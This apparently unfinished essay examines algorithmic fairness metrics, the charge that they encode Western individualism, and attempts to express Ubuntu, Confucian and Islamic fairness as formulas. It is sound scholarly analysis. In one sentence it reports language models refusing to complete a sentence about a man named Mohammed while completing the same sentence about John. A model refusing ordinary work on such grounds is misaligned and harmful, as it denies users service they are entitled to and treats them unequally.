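# Translating between ethical frameworks in deployed AI systems

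## What do fairness metrics measure, and what is the objection to universal ones?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help decide who gets a loan, which job applicants a recruiter sees and which patients enter a care programme. Developers and auditors check whether these systems treat people fairly by using fairness metrics, which are formulas that compare a system's decisions or errors across groups or individuals and set a condition under which they count as fair. The people these decisions affect belong to many moral traditions, the moral concepts, practices and arguments that communities carry on over time and dispute among themselves. Some critics hold that the usual metrics rest on Western individualist assumptions. They want systems that adapt to the community they serve and can translate between ethical frameworks.

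Fairness metrics can be written into law, as in New York City's rules on hiring tools. In 2023 the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) adopted rules under a local law that barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it had undergone a bias audit within the past year. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor calculates the selection rate for each race, ethnicity and sex category, then divides it by the rate of the most selected category to get an "impact ratio".

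Tests of this type have lost much of their federal backing in American lending. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, which allege that a policy burdens one group more than another whatever its intent. Other federal agencies had done the same. Two organisations sued in October over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's cuts to its fair-lending rules, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them.

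*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) describes an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It ranked people by what their treatment had cost and rejected African-American patients, including people who needed the care, at a higher rate than white patients.

### The group metrics

Here, D = 1 means a favourable decision, Y = 1 means the person in fact qualifies (would repay the loan, do the job well or benefit from the care), and G is the person's group, a or b. So P(D = 1 | G = a) is the probability of a favourable decision for someone in group a.

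Demographic parity holds when each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, thought this a poor definition of fairness and proposed two others. Equal opportunity holds when those who qualify have the same chance of selection in each group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

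Equalized odds keeps that condition and adds a matching one for those who do not qualify:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

For a bank, equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan whichever group they come from. It places no requirement on how the bank treats people who would default. Equalized odds does. (Individual fairness, which requires similar decisions for people who are similar for the purpose at hand, compares persons instead of groups; the difficulty, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes, lies in defining "similar".)

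These formulas need only the decision, the group and, except for demographic parity, the true outcome. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they ignore what the other data about a person mean and how the system used them. They can therefore be used on a system whose workings are secret. But Hardt and colleagues also prove that two situations people would judge differently can produce identical statistics, in which case no oblivious metric can tell them apart.

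### A pool of 200 applicants

Suppose an employer receives 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B. Fifty applicants in A are qualified, and 25 in B. If the employer hires 40 people from each group, the selection rate is 40% in both and demographic parity holds, but at least 15 of the 40 people hired from B are unqualified. An employer who hired 40 qualified people from A and 40 unqualified people from B would also meet demographic parity, because the metric compares only selection rates. Hardt and colleagues raise this objection and point out that the pattern can arise without malice when a system has little training data on one of the groups.

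Suppose the employer hires 80% of the qualified applicants in each group and nobody else, which means 40 people from A and 20 from B. Equalized odds holds, because a qualified applicant has an 80% chance in either group and an unqualified applicant has none. Demographic parity fails, because the employer hires 40% of A and 20% of B. Under New York's formula, the impact ratio for B is 0.5, below the 0.8 in the "80% rule" of American legal writing.

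Someone who thinks unfair schooling produced the gap in qualifications may prefer the first selection, while someone who thinks a job should go to a person able to do it will prefer the second, and counting applicants will not resolve their disagreement.

Equal error rates can also conflict with making a score or decision equally reliable in each group. A risk score is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the actual rates in each group, so that about 30% of the people given a 30% chance of qualifying do qualify, in both A and B. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that when groups have different base rates (here, different shares of qualified people) and prediction is imperfect, no score can be calibrated in both groups and also balance its errors between them. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction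 with disparate impact*, proved a similar result for yes-or-no classifications. If base rates differ and positive predictions are right equally often in both groups, but not always, the groups cannot have the same error rates.

The second selection shows why. The employer rejected 60 people from A, of whom 10 were qualified, and 80 from B, of whom 5 were, so a rejected applicant from A was more likely to be qualified. Suppose, more realistically, that the employer also hires 20% of the unqualified applicants in each group by mistake. Equalized odds still holds, but the employer now hires 40 qualified and 10 unqualified people from A, and 20 qualified and 15 unqualified people from B. Since 80% of the recruits from A are qualified, compared with 57% of those from B, a manager who noticed would have a reason to treat them differently.

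This arithmetic explains a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. According to Chouldechova, the news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that a high-risk rating was right equally often for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and with base rates that far apart, a tool that met Northpointe's standard could not also meet ProPublica's.

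The trade-off that Kleinberg and colleagues proved applies to a panel of human judges as well as to software. It would also apply in any culture where people wanted both properties and the base rates differed. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Whoever picks a metric needs a moral reason for the choice, and the critics suspect that those reasons have come from one part of the world.

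### The charge of Western individualism

Ahmad (2025) argues in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* that a universal fairness metric "risks imposing Western individualism as moral default". Ahmad holds that algorithmic fairness as the West developed it often presumes that persons are autonomous agents, that fairness is equal treatment, and that justice comes from impartial procedure. The alleged assumption that fairness is about separate persons with separate interests and choices can be called the individualist default, though the charge is stronger in some senses of "individualist" than in others.

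Ahmad discusses the AI surrogate, a proposed system that predicts what an incapacitated patient would have chosen. Its appeal is that relatives, who make that guess today, are often wrong. The main example is the do-not-resuscitate order, an instruction not to attempt revival if the patient's heart stops. In American data, Black patients have such orders less often than white patients. A designer who enforced demographic parity would make the surrogate recommend them at equal rates. Yet some of the gap may reflect what patients value, and some may reflect mistrust of hospitals or bad communication. Equal rates would remove the gap regardless of its cause, a result that Ahmad calls "moral homogenization". Like other oblivious metrics, demographic parity cannot distinguish a patient who has no order out of conviction from one who never had a proper conversation with a doctor.

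The objection to equalized odds is different. A mistaken recommendation against resuscitation can lead to a death, while clinicians and relatives can still revisit a mistaken recommendation in favour of it. Ahmad therefore wants developers to penalise the first error more heavily. This is sensible and compatible with equalized odds, which requires each error rate to match across groups but does not specify which error is worse.

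Individualism starts to matter to the argument when two patients have similar medical records, but one puts personal choice first and the other puts duty to family or to God first. A surrogate based only on the records would treat both patients the same and misrepresent at least one.

Ahmad proposes ethical localisation, which means adapting a system's parameters, explanations and consent procedures to the values of the community that uses it. The parameters would sit in "ethics middleware", a configurable software layer between the predictive model and its users that applies the fairness settings for the context. Families would receive explanations in language they can follow and in terms that fit their moral outlook. Patients or their surrogates could revise consent as an illness progressed. In a Confucian setting, the system might help relatives negotiate a decision instead of predicting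 one person's preference. The goal is "moral interoperability", a system's ability to translate between ethical frameworks "without erasing their differences".

This programme is attractive but thin. Ahmad gives no procedure for the translation and no test of whether it has succeeded, though the paper does call for studies that compare localised systems with generic ones. The paper also keeps universal thresholds. One of the measures it suggests for routine audits is a demographic parity gap of less than 5%. If Black and white patients at a hospital really did differ in their wishes by more than that, a surrogate that followed every patient's wishes would fail the audit.

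AI surrogates are also hypothetical. Ahmad wrote in October 2025 that they had not entered clinical practice, and *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) still discusses such preference predictors as a proposal. But the objection is to the metric, so it applies to systems already in use. Demographic parity is the same formula in a hospital, a bank and a recruitment office, and people turned down for a loan or a job may want an explanation just as a patient's family would.

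Extending this objection from end-of-life care to hiring and lending still needs some argument. Ahmad says that conventional fairness frameworks fail at the end of life because their designers had "distributive contexts" in mind, in which somebody hands out a good. Jobs and loans are goods of this kind, so one could accept everything the paper says about dying patients and still think the metrics adequate for credit.

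Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* that fairness testing of AI systems in general applies Western notions of equity and harm, and measures demographic parity over Western demographic categories. A system that passes is then treated as neutral everywhere, and may end up "imposing individualistic frameworks on collectivist societies". Their point about categories is easy to confirm, since New York's audit takes its categories from a form that American employers file with a federal agency, and an auditor in India would need others, including caste. The claim about individualism is harder to confirm, and they offer no measurement to support it in what is a vision paper, written to set a research agenda. They also usefully warn those who hope to localise by consulting communities that a fairness test demanding full transparency from a model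 may clash with a community's rule that certain knowledge stays inside it.

### Where the objection came from

Ahmad cites Mohamed and colleagues, who applied decolonial theory to AI, for the sentence about Western individualism, but the citation supports that sentence less closely than it appears to. Decolonial theory studies how patterns of power from colonial rule persist after it ends, in knowledge and values as well as in economies.

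In their passage on algorithmic fairness, Mohamed and colleagues write that a "true" definition of fairness often depends on political and social factors. They draw on the sociologist Aníbal Quijano to ask whom mainstream notions of fairness protect, and to suggest that excluding certain groups continues a colonial pattern. They cite newer metrics, which use causal models or interaction to account for more of the human context, as a response to that question, and do not conclude that metrics should be abandoned. In a separate passage on dialogue between cultures, they object that universal ethics often generalises a dominant framework, and they favour pluralism and local design. They do not criticise fairness metrics as individualistic in either passage.

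Their paper thus supports half of Ahmad's objection, the worry that a supposedly universal standard may be the standard of whoever had the power to set it. Ahmad adds the claim that this standard is individualist, but states it in general terms without citing a source. Either claim can be true without the other. A foreign regulator might impose a metric that suits local ideas of fairness very well, and a community might freely adopt one that leaves out everything its members believe about family.

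It is therefore an open question whether the charge is true. Answering it requires looking at the mathematics and at what people in different countries say they find fair. The proposed solution also raises the question of whether a system can translate between moral traditions at all.

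## Do fairness metrics assume an individualist view of persons?

The argument against fairness metrics has three premises: every metric rests on some assumption about persons or about what fairness is, that assumption is individualist, and people outside the West do not share it. Anyone who accepts all three has reason to think that auditors who use a standard metric outside the West also export a moral view.

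That metrics carry assumptions is hard to deny. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, write that any definition of fairness "necessarily encodes social goals in mathematical formalism". Whether people outside the West think differently is partly a matter for surveys. Much of the charge therefore depends on the word "individualist", which can mean at least four things:

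- Only individuals count morally, and a group matters only because its members do.
- It is possible to measure one person's interests apart from everybody else's.
- Fairness is a matter of who receives a good, and not of how people stand to one another.
- The individual is the unit to count, as opposed to the household or the village.

A person can hold any of these views without the others. An economist may believe that only individuals matter and still count households, because the available data describe households.

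None of the formulas has a term for the autonomy that Ahmad says they presume. In an AI surrogate, the designer introduces that assumption earlier, by defining the correct answer, Y, as what the patient alone would have chosen. A designer could instead define Y as the decision the family would reach together. Equal opportunity would then compare, across groups, how often the system recommended an order to families who would have agreed on one.

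### Group metrics and the individual

Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds restrict the rates at which groups receive decisions. They don't limit what happens to any particular member, so they fit poorly with the belief that only individuals count. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) objected to demographic parity for this reason in *Fairness Through Awareness*. In one of their cases, the ablest students in a minority community go into science and engineering and the weaker ones into finance, while the rest of the population does the reverse. An organisation unaware of this cultural difference might look for talent among people with a background in economics. It can recruit from both groups at equal rates and still miss the minority's best people. Parity for a whole group also doesn't guarantee parity for its subgroups, so a lender could approve women and men at equal rates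 while refusing every widow.

Group fairness metrics are compatible both with the belief that only individuals matter and with its denial. Someone who cares only about individuals may still watch group rates, because a gap suggests that people are being disadvantaged for belonging to a group. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that individual and group fairness do not fundamentally conflict. Maxmin fairness, a measure that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* adopts in part, comes closer to assuming that only individuals matter, because it gives priority to the most disadvantaged individuals.

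### Individual fairness and the distance between two people

Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness as a remedy. Their condition, for every pair of people x and y, is:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) is the set of chances the system gives person x, such as a 70% chance of a loan and a 30% chance of refusal. Here D is a distance that measures how far apart two people's chances are. The other distance, d, measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1. If x has a 70% chance of a loan and d(x, y) is 0.1, then y's chance must lie between 60% and 80%. If d(x, y) is 0, they must have the same chance, and if it is 1, the condition does not restrict their chances.

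The condition that similar people be treated similarly rules out very little on its own. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, imagines a system that recommends rejecting every college applicant. The system meets the condition because it treats everyone the same way, but able applicants can still complain. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls the principle empty without a substantive idea of fairness to determine which cases are alike.

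The moral decision is therefore which d to use, since the formula is the same for any d. Ahmad's two patients have similar records but different values. If d compares only their records, the distance between them is close to 0 and the system must give them nearly the same recommendation. If d also compares their values, the system may treat them differently.

Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose d or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. They also allowed d to correct for historical disadvantage. If a group has had less chance to develop its abilities, a designer can set the distances so that its strongest members count as close to the strongest members of the rest of the population, even if their present qualifications differ. This requires a judgement about groups and their past, which conflicts with the view of individual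 fairness as a theory of isolated persons.

When the true distances between people are unknown, Dwork and colleagues would accept the best approximation "as agreed upon by society". *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) objects that similarity between people is contested, and that papers on individual fairness tend to play this down. Fleisher adds that some of the relevant values have no common scale, which makes the distance metric d impossible to construct for many tasks. The difficulty is likely to be worst where several moral traditions meet, since their members may disagree about whether a difference in two patients' sense of duty to their parents is relevant.

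Counterfactual fairness compares a person with an imagined version of the same person, rather than with someone else. Fish and Stark (2022) define it in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* as the requirement that the probability of a decision stay the same if the person's group membership changes. To calculate this, a designer needs a causal model of which facts about people influence which others. The test assumes that somebody could have had a different race or religion and remained the same person, and people who regard membership as part of who they are may reject that assumption. Ahmad makes a related objection and prefers a version that permits some causal paths and blocks others. A patient's culture could then affect the recommendation through the patient's wishes, but not through biased record-keeping. Somebody still has to decide which paths are legitimate.

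### Measuring people separately

The assumption that one person's interests are separable from another's has a firmer basis in the mathematics. Mitchell and colleagues note that evaluations of predictive systems generally assess each decision on its own and add up the results, as if a decision about one person had no effect on anyone else's outcome. As a counterexample, they describe a family in which refusing one member a loan affects another's ability to repay. They compare the practice to utilitarianism, which represents social welfare as a sum of individual utilities.

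Equal opportunity and equalized odds also have this problem because they use Y. Suppose a brother and sister apply for separate loans to open a shop together. Each would repay if both got loans but default if the other was refused. Whether the sister qualifies then depends on the lender's decision about her brother, and the same is true for him, so an auditor has no fixed value of Y for either of them. Demographic parity does not use Y, but an auditor who treats equal approval rates as equal benefit still assumes that the benefit of a loan to one person does not depend on decisions about others.

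Individual fairness also has a version of this problem. Suppose the lender gives each sibling a 50% chance of a loan. It could toss one coin for the pair and lend to both or neither, and when both borrow, both repay. Or it could toss a coin to choose which sibling gets a loan, and that sibling always defaults. Each sibling has a 50% chance under both procedures, so the condition that Dwork and colleagues set does not distinguish between them.

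Measuring each person separately misdescribes American families too, since they also share money. It probably does more harm where relatives usually borrow and repay together. Credit data can add to the harm. Mitchell and colleagues point out that some repayment records cover only formal banks, although immigrant communities have, at least historically, relied more on informal lending. This cultural bias in the data would remain whatever view of persons the metric assumed.

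### Counting households and counting adults

The unit is easier to change. Suppose two communities, P and Q, each have 100 adults, who live in 50 households in P and 20 in Q. A lender makes 20 loans in P and 8 in Q, with at most one per household.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 100 | 100 |
| Households | 50 | 20 |
| Loans | 20 | 8 |
| Share of households with a loan | 40% | 40% |
| Share of adults with a loan | 20% | 8% |

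Demographic parity holds if the auditor counts households but not adults. The impact ratio that New York uses for hiring tools would be 0.4 if calculated by adult. To equalise the approval rates for adults without lending twice to any household or making fewer loans in P, the lender would have to approve every household in Q while still refusing 60% of those in P.

If borrowers share the money with the other adults in their households, and those households are of average size, then 40 adults benefit in each community and the household count is more accurate. If borrowers keep the money for themselves, the adult count is more accurate.

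Counting households can also hide disparities between men and women. Suppose that all 28 loans are in a man's name and that half the adults in each community are women. The rate for men is then 40% in P and 16% in Q, and the rate for women is zero in both, yet the household figures show parity. A woman in Q who wants credit of her own has a complaint that only individual figures can reveal.

The formula for demographic parity applies equally to either count. The individual is the usual unit because designers and regulators chose it, and a community could choose another. That does not mean it should, and the women in this example would have reason to object.

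### The cultural critique of fairness testing

Barcomb and colleagues do not test the charge that fairness metrics are individualistic against each metric. Their summary of the field also repeats almost the opposite complaint, that a system can meet group fairness while blatantly discriminating against individuals. Both complaints could be right if "individualistic" means something other than concern for individuals, but Barcomb and colleagues do not specify what it means.

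Their more specific objections are stronger. Testers often use the majority group's performance as the benchmark, so any difference from it looks like a deficiency. This is a fault in how testers use the metric, since swapping groups a and b in the equation for demographic parity changes nothing. They also want testers to consider how people experience an error. A mistake in a chatbot's reply may look trivial in the scores but still come across as a slight that erodes a person's trust.

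They also defend the right to refuse AI systems. A city may adopt a predictive policing tool without residents' consent, and some communities may see no point in making such a tool fairer. Fairness metrics don't address this objection because, as Mitchell and colleagues observe, meeting a fairness definition may show that a system allocates decisions fairly, but not that any of the available decisions is acceptable. A lender could satisfy every metric in a village that had asked for a different kind of credit, or none at all.

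### What people receive and how they stand to one another

Relational fairness is the view that fairness depends on how people relate to one another, not only on what each receives. Western philosophers have argued for a version of it, called "relational equality", for decades. The Blog of the APA's *relational egalitarianism is not about egalitarian relationships* (2021) credits John Rawls with the idea that justice is fundamentally about distribution, and describes a challenge to it led by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Anderson's 1999 essay *What Is the Point of Equality?* argued that the aim of equality is a community whose members relate to one another as equals. A society could give everyone an equal income and still fall short of this aim if some members had to defer to others.

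Fish and Stark apply this idea to hiring. In their model, a candidate who accepts a wage of w gains w − 1, since a person without a job starts at a loss of 1, and the firm gains 2 − w. A wage of 1.5 leaves each with 0.5. Suppose both sides wrongly believe the candidate could get only 0.5 elsewhere, and the firm expects to find nobody cheaper. The firm offers 0.5 and the candidate accepts, ending at −0.5. Because neither turns to the market, neither learns the market wage. Fish and Stark call an outcome like this "blatantly unfair" when another stable outcome would have left both sides with a gain.

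If the firm makes the same poor offer to every candidate, it satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds, individual fairness and counterfactual fairness. Fish and Stark also prove that the same set of offers can lead to a blatantly unfair outcome or an unobjectionable one, depending on what the parties believe, so no metric that uses only the firm's decision rule can distinguish the two.

This is stronger evidence against relying on parity than for relational fairness. A minimum wage would prevent the bad outcome, and it is a rule about what people receive. Fish and Stark accept that a requirement to maximise the smaller share would solve the problem in their example, and acknowledge that they have not produced a full formal model of relational equality.

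*What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (Kong, 2025) makes a stronger case because it concerns harms that are not shortages. Kong cites image classifiers that often mistook South Asian bridegrooms' wedding clothes for chain mail, and language models that completed a sentence about a man called John boarding a plane but refused when the man was called Mohammed. Developers often treat such harms as an imbalance in a model's outputs and correct the proportions. Kong argues that this leaves the underlying hierarchy in place. For instance, showing wealthy white men when a user asks for pictures of shoplifters does little for the standing of the poor South Asian women the model used to show.

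Kong, following Anderson, argues that a society cannot share out respect as it does other goods, because esteem and standing exist between people and cannot be divided into portions. Even if a defender of the distributive view proposed equal portions of respect, the reason for making them equal would be that people are moral equals, which is the relational principle. Kong still thinks distribution matters, because a job site that shows men to employers more often than women deprives women of opportunities.

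Western philosophers therefore disagree about distribution among themselves as well as with other traditions. Ahmad draws on two Western philosophers, Nancy Fraser and Axel Honneth, in describing relational fairness. The designers of metrics adopted the views of one Western school. Kong finds that most work on the moral basis of machine-learning fairness relies on distributive equality, especially equality of opportunity.

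Relational equality also keeps some form of individualism. Anderson starts from the equal moral worth of all individuals and objects to lasting hierarchies between social groups. Ahmad suggests that a surrogate in a Confucian setting might respect hierarchy within the family. A relational egalitarian and a Confucian could agree that demographic parity leaves out relationships but disagree about which relationships are fair.

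### Are metrics neutral tools?

A defender of metrics can accept much of this criticism and reply that anyone can change a formula's inputs. Dwork and colleagues describe their method as "agnostic" about whether the similarity metric d is correct, and an auditor can count households instead of adults. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) defines a general group metric that includes demographic parity as a special case and allows the benefit of a decision to differ between qualified and unqualified people.

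Users can also derive the settings from a theory of justice. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) follows an argument from Rawls's principles to equal false positive rates as a metric for a bank. Under this metric, people who would default have the same chance of a loan in each group. A different theory could lead to a different metric. It may also be possible to model some social comparisons. *Perceived Fairness in Networks* (2025) treats the sense of discrimination as arising when people compare their outcomes with those of their peers.

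Critics can reply that inputs have defaults, and that the people a system judges rarely set them. Employers in New York, for instance, cannot replace the city's audit categories with ones they think fairer. This objection is about who has the power to choose the settings, and giving communities a say in them would partly address it.

To drop the assumption of separate interests, an auditor would need to know who depends on whom. Lenders and employers seldom record this, and applicants may not want to disclose it. And if Kong is right that standing cannot be divided into portions, no choice of unit or distance will let a parity metric compare it. The defence therefore works well against the claim that metrics must count individuals, but much less well against the claim that they measure only what people receive.

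## Can Ubuntu, Confucian or Islamic ideas of fairness be written as a metric?

Parity metrics compare what people receive but miss much of how they relate to one another. Some moral traditions start from relationships, so their adherents might devise a metric that captures more of this. The metric would have to specify what an auditor should count in a lender's or employer's records and which results are fair.

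### Ubuntu as a moral theory

"Ubuntu" means humanness in the Nguni languages of southern Africa. It also names an ethic that its adherents often sum up as "a person is a person through other persons". Many South African lawyers and intellectuals think the idea is too vague for public use, and one commentator complained that its meaning in court "depends on what a judge had for breakfast". In *Ubuntu as a moral theory and human rights in South Africa*, Metz (2011) quotes this remark and tries to answer it with a precise principle.

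Metz explains that in southern African usage, someone can be more or less of a person, and people become more fully persons through communal relationships. These relationships combine what Metz calls identity and solidarity. People identify with each other when they think of themselves as a "we", feel pride or shame at what the group does, and work together towards shared ends. They show solidarity when they help each other for the other's sake, out of sympathy. Workers and managers may identify with each other without solidarity, and an anonymous donor shows solidarity without identity. In Metz's theory, an action is right if it honours relationships that have both qualities, and wrong if it fails to respect those relationships or people's capacity for them.

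Metz asks people to honour communal relationships, which roughly means being as friendly as they can and encouraging friendliness in others without using very unfriendly means. If he had instead asked them to produce as much community as possible, a doctor following that instruction might kill a healthy patient and give the organs to three others whose survival would lead to more communal relationships in the long run.

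The distinction matters because developers usually build AI systems to maximise a score. A hiring system, for example, might predict how well each possible team would get on and pick the most harmonious one. If the current staff are prejudiced against a minority, the system will reject minority applicants, since hiring them would cause friction. Metz's principle rules this out, because respecting people who have done nothing unfriendly means treating them in a friendly way.

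A programmer could add a list of forbidden means, such as rejecting people because others dislike them, and software handles such constraints well. But identity and solidarity also consist of attitudes, and a database contains little evidence of them. For example, two lenders may give a struggling borrower the same extra month to pay, one out of sympathy and the other to save on court fees.

Kinship poses a different difficulty for a metric. In a chapter of *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (Okyere-Manu, 2021), Metz argues on African grounds against AI that maximises utility, which appeals to programmers partly because it looks quantifiable. One ground is the belief, common among African ethicists, that people should help their families before strangers. Metz thinks a household robot should by default save its owner's mother before a visitor. Yet Metz also explains the appeal of impartial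 policies by remarking that officials who used public jobs or money to benefit their families would act unjustly. A metric that gave extra weight to kin would therefore have to account for whether someone was acting as a relative or as an official.

Metz also argues that peoples may have rights of their own, as the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights provides. The usual fairness metrics compare individuals, or groups treated as collections of individuals, and have no term for a right that belongs to the group itself.

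### Disputes over Ubuntu

Metz's theory is a philosophical construction that leaves out the ancestors and the God-given life force of traditional thought, and Metz does not claim that it describes what any southern African people believes. Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, objects that Metz refuses to base morality on metaphysics but then derives people's moral status from their properties, which is a kind of metaphysics. Flikschuh asks whether Metz has rejected metaphysical grounding in general or only its African forms. A metric based on Metz's principle would encode one modern, secular interpretation of Ubuntu.

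A second dispute is about whether a theory that treats communal harmony as the most fundamental value can ground individual freedom and human rights. Oyowe (2013) argued in *Strange Bedfellows* that it cannot. Metz (2014) replied that the theory explains many such rights, including civil liberties and rights to economic resources. The reply has some force, since the theory bases dignity on each person's capacity for community, which a person keeps even in solitary confinement.

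Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) reports a feminist criticism of Ubuntu by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who argue that patriarchal interpretations can reproduce the marginalisation of women and that the ethic must address unequal power between the sexes. The same problem affects measurement. A household in which a wife never contradicts her husband may look very harmonious, and a lender that scored families on harmony would reward it.

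### Ubuntu applied to AI

Sabelo Mhlambi uses Ubuntu mainly to diagnose what is wrong with automated decisions. The Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) presents his thesis that the harms of such systems are in essence violations of Ubuntu's relational idea of a person. Wright's *Research summary* (2020) explains that Mhlambi thinks Western thought made rationality the mark of a person, whereas Ubuntu defines a person by how they relate to the community. Someone whose conduct damages social progress, social harmony or human dignity can lose the standing of a person, but can also regain it.

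Mhlambi's advice is about procedure, although an auditor might try to score a hiring system on those three values. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A* (2020), Mhlambi says that a process which seeks fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow", and accepts the delay. Two firms could have identical software and selection rates even if one spent a year meeting with job seekers and the other bought the software off the shelf. An audit of only the software and its selection rates would miss that difference.

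*Algorithmic injustice* (Birhane, 2021) rejects the search for a formula more openly. It objects to turning contested social questions into mathematical problems, and argues that ethics should start from the experience of the people whom algorithms harm most. It offers critical reflection and "not 'solutions'". A lender following this approach would ask the people it turns away how refusal affects them, and be prepared to conclude that it should not automate the decision.

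Emedolu and Okeke (2026) are more hopeful about algorithms. In *The Philosophical Foundation of Fairness in Machine Learning*, they list demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration, then argue that Ubuntu would have algorithms prioritize collective welfare and the protection of vulnerable communities. They do not define collective welfare or alter any of the metrics. Afrika Techno Policy complains that writers across the literature do the same, praising Ubuntu's values without showing how they would change a decision.

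### Confucian roles and partiality to kin

Confucian ethics ties good conduct to a person's roles, such as child, parent or physician. Ahmad describes fairness in this tradition as relational harmony, which people achieve by fulfilling their roles with *ren* (humaneness, or concern for others) and *li* (ritual propriety). *Li* covers the conduct that suits each relationship, from mourning a parent to greeting a guest.

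In Confucian ethics, partiality to kin can be a duty. In the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, a governor boasts of a man so upright that he testified against his father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that among his people fathers cover for sons and sons for fathers, and that uprightness lies in doing so. The fourth-century BC Confucian Mencius attacked the rival Mohist school for teaching equal care for everyone, which he thought amounted to denying one's father.

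Confucians have long disagreed about how far kinship should yield to other duties, so following Confucian ethics does not necessarily mean that a loan officer should lend to cousins. Mencius says that if the sage-king Shun's father committed murder, Shun would let the judge arrest him, then give up the throne and flee with him rather than use his office to protect him. By analogy, an officer whose brother applies for a loan should hand the file to a colleague. But Mencius also defends Shun for giving a territory to his wicked brother, which looks much more like favouritism. The *Xunzi*, another early Confucian text, advises following what is right over following one's father.

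These duties are hard to express as weights, with a high number for a parent and a low one for a stranger, because the weights differ from person to person. A father has a special reason to help his son, and the father of a rival applicant has the same reason to help his. A lender that serves both families needs a single ranking, and it can't get one from either father's weights.

Some narrower requirements could be written as a formula. An auditor could count the decisions officers made about their own relatives. A lender could test whether the money an applicant sends to elderly parents predicts reliable repayment, instead of treating it only as an expense. *Li* is harder to capture because it concerns the manner of an act, and an elderly applicant may receive the right decision in an insulting way.

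### Islamic justice, trust and consultation

According to Ahmad, Islamic ethics bases fairness on *adl* (divine justice) and mercy. Life is an *amana* (a trust from God), and people should make difficult decisions through *shura* (consultation). Ahmad applies these ideas to resuscitation, but they are also relevant to decisions about jobs and credit.

The Quran's fourth chapter tells believers to deliver trusts to those entitled to them and to judge with justice. The medieval jurist Ibn Taymiyya applied the verse to public appointments, arguing that an official who passes over the best candidate in favor of a relative betrays a trust. The same chapter requires believers to bear witness justly even against their parents and kin.

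For hiring, this is quite close to the equal opportunity metric, which is weaker in one respect. An employer who picked at random among the qualified applicants would satisfy the metric, but Ibn Taymiyya wanted the most suitable person to be chosen.

The Quran forbids *riba*, usually understood as interest, and asks creditors to give a debtor in difficulty more time. An auditor can check a loan contract for both. Parity metrics don't measure either, so a bank that charged everyone 20% interest could still pass by approving the same share of applicants from each group. Muslims disagree about what the ban covers. Most scholars of Islamic finance apply it to all interest on loans, but in 1989 Muhammad Sayyid Tantawi, then Egypt's grand mufti, accepted fixed returns on certain investment certificates.

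Muslim jurists also dispute whether a leader who consults others must follow their advice. If the advice is not binding, a bank could satisfy *shura* (consultation) by recording that it held a meeting. If it is binding, an auditor could check whether the bank acted on it. Neither check would show that anyone listened with an open mind. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) notes more broadly that traditions vary internally, as Islam does between Sunni and Shiite thought, so a designer who wants to encode "Islamic values" must first decide whose values to use.

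### An illustration with two couples

None of the three traditions reduces to a formula, but a formula might capture part of their ideas of fairness. Suppose two couples, each a man and a woman, apply for two places on a training course. The organiser can give both places to couple 1, or give one to the man in couple 1 and the other to the woman in couple 2. Either way, half the men and half the women get a place, so demographic parity by gender holds.

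Now let each person's welfare be their own outcome plus half their partner's:

Wᵢ = xᵢ + ½xₚ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the person gets a place and 0 otherwise, and xₚ is the same for the partner.

| | Both places to couple 1 | One place to each couple |
|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Woman 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Man 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Woman 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 |
| Worst-off person | 0 | 0.5 |

The relational term captures a difference between the two options that gender parity misses, but only if the organiser also cares about the worst-off person. Total welfare is the same in both options whatever the weight on the partner's outcome, so maximising it would not decide between them. Without the relational term, concern for the worst-off would also fail to separate the options, because somebody scores 0 in both. Counting couples is simpler and works as well here, because it shows that one option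 leaves a couple with nothing.

The weight of one half represents the whole quality of a relationship. Suppose the course is in a distant city, and a partner without a place must stay behind with the children. If one partner's success then takes half a point from the other, the weight becomes −½. Splitting the places now leaves the worst-off person at −0.5, while giving both to couple 1 leaves that person at 0, so the ranking reverses. The organiser could learn this by asking the couples, but the formula assigns no value to asking. It also treats an organiser who splits the places out of concern for both families the same as one who does so to avoid complaints.

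### Published formal models

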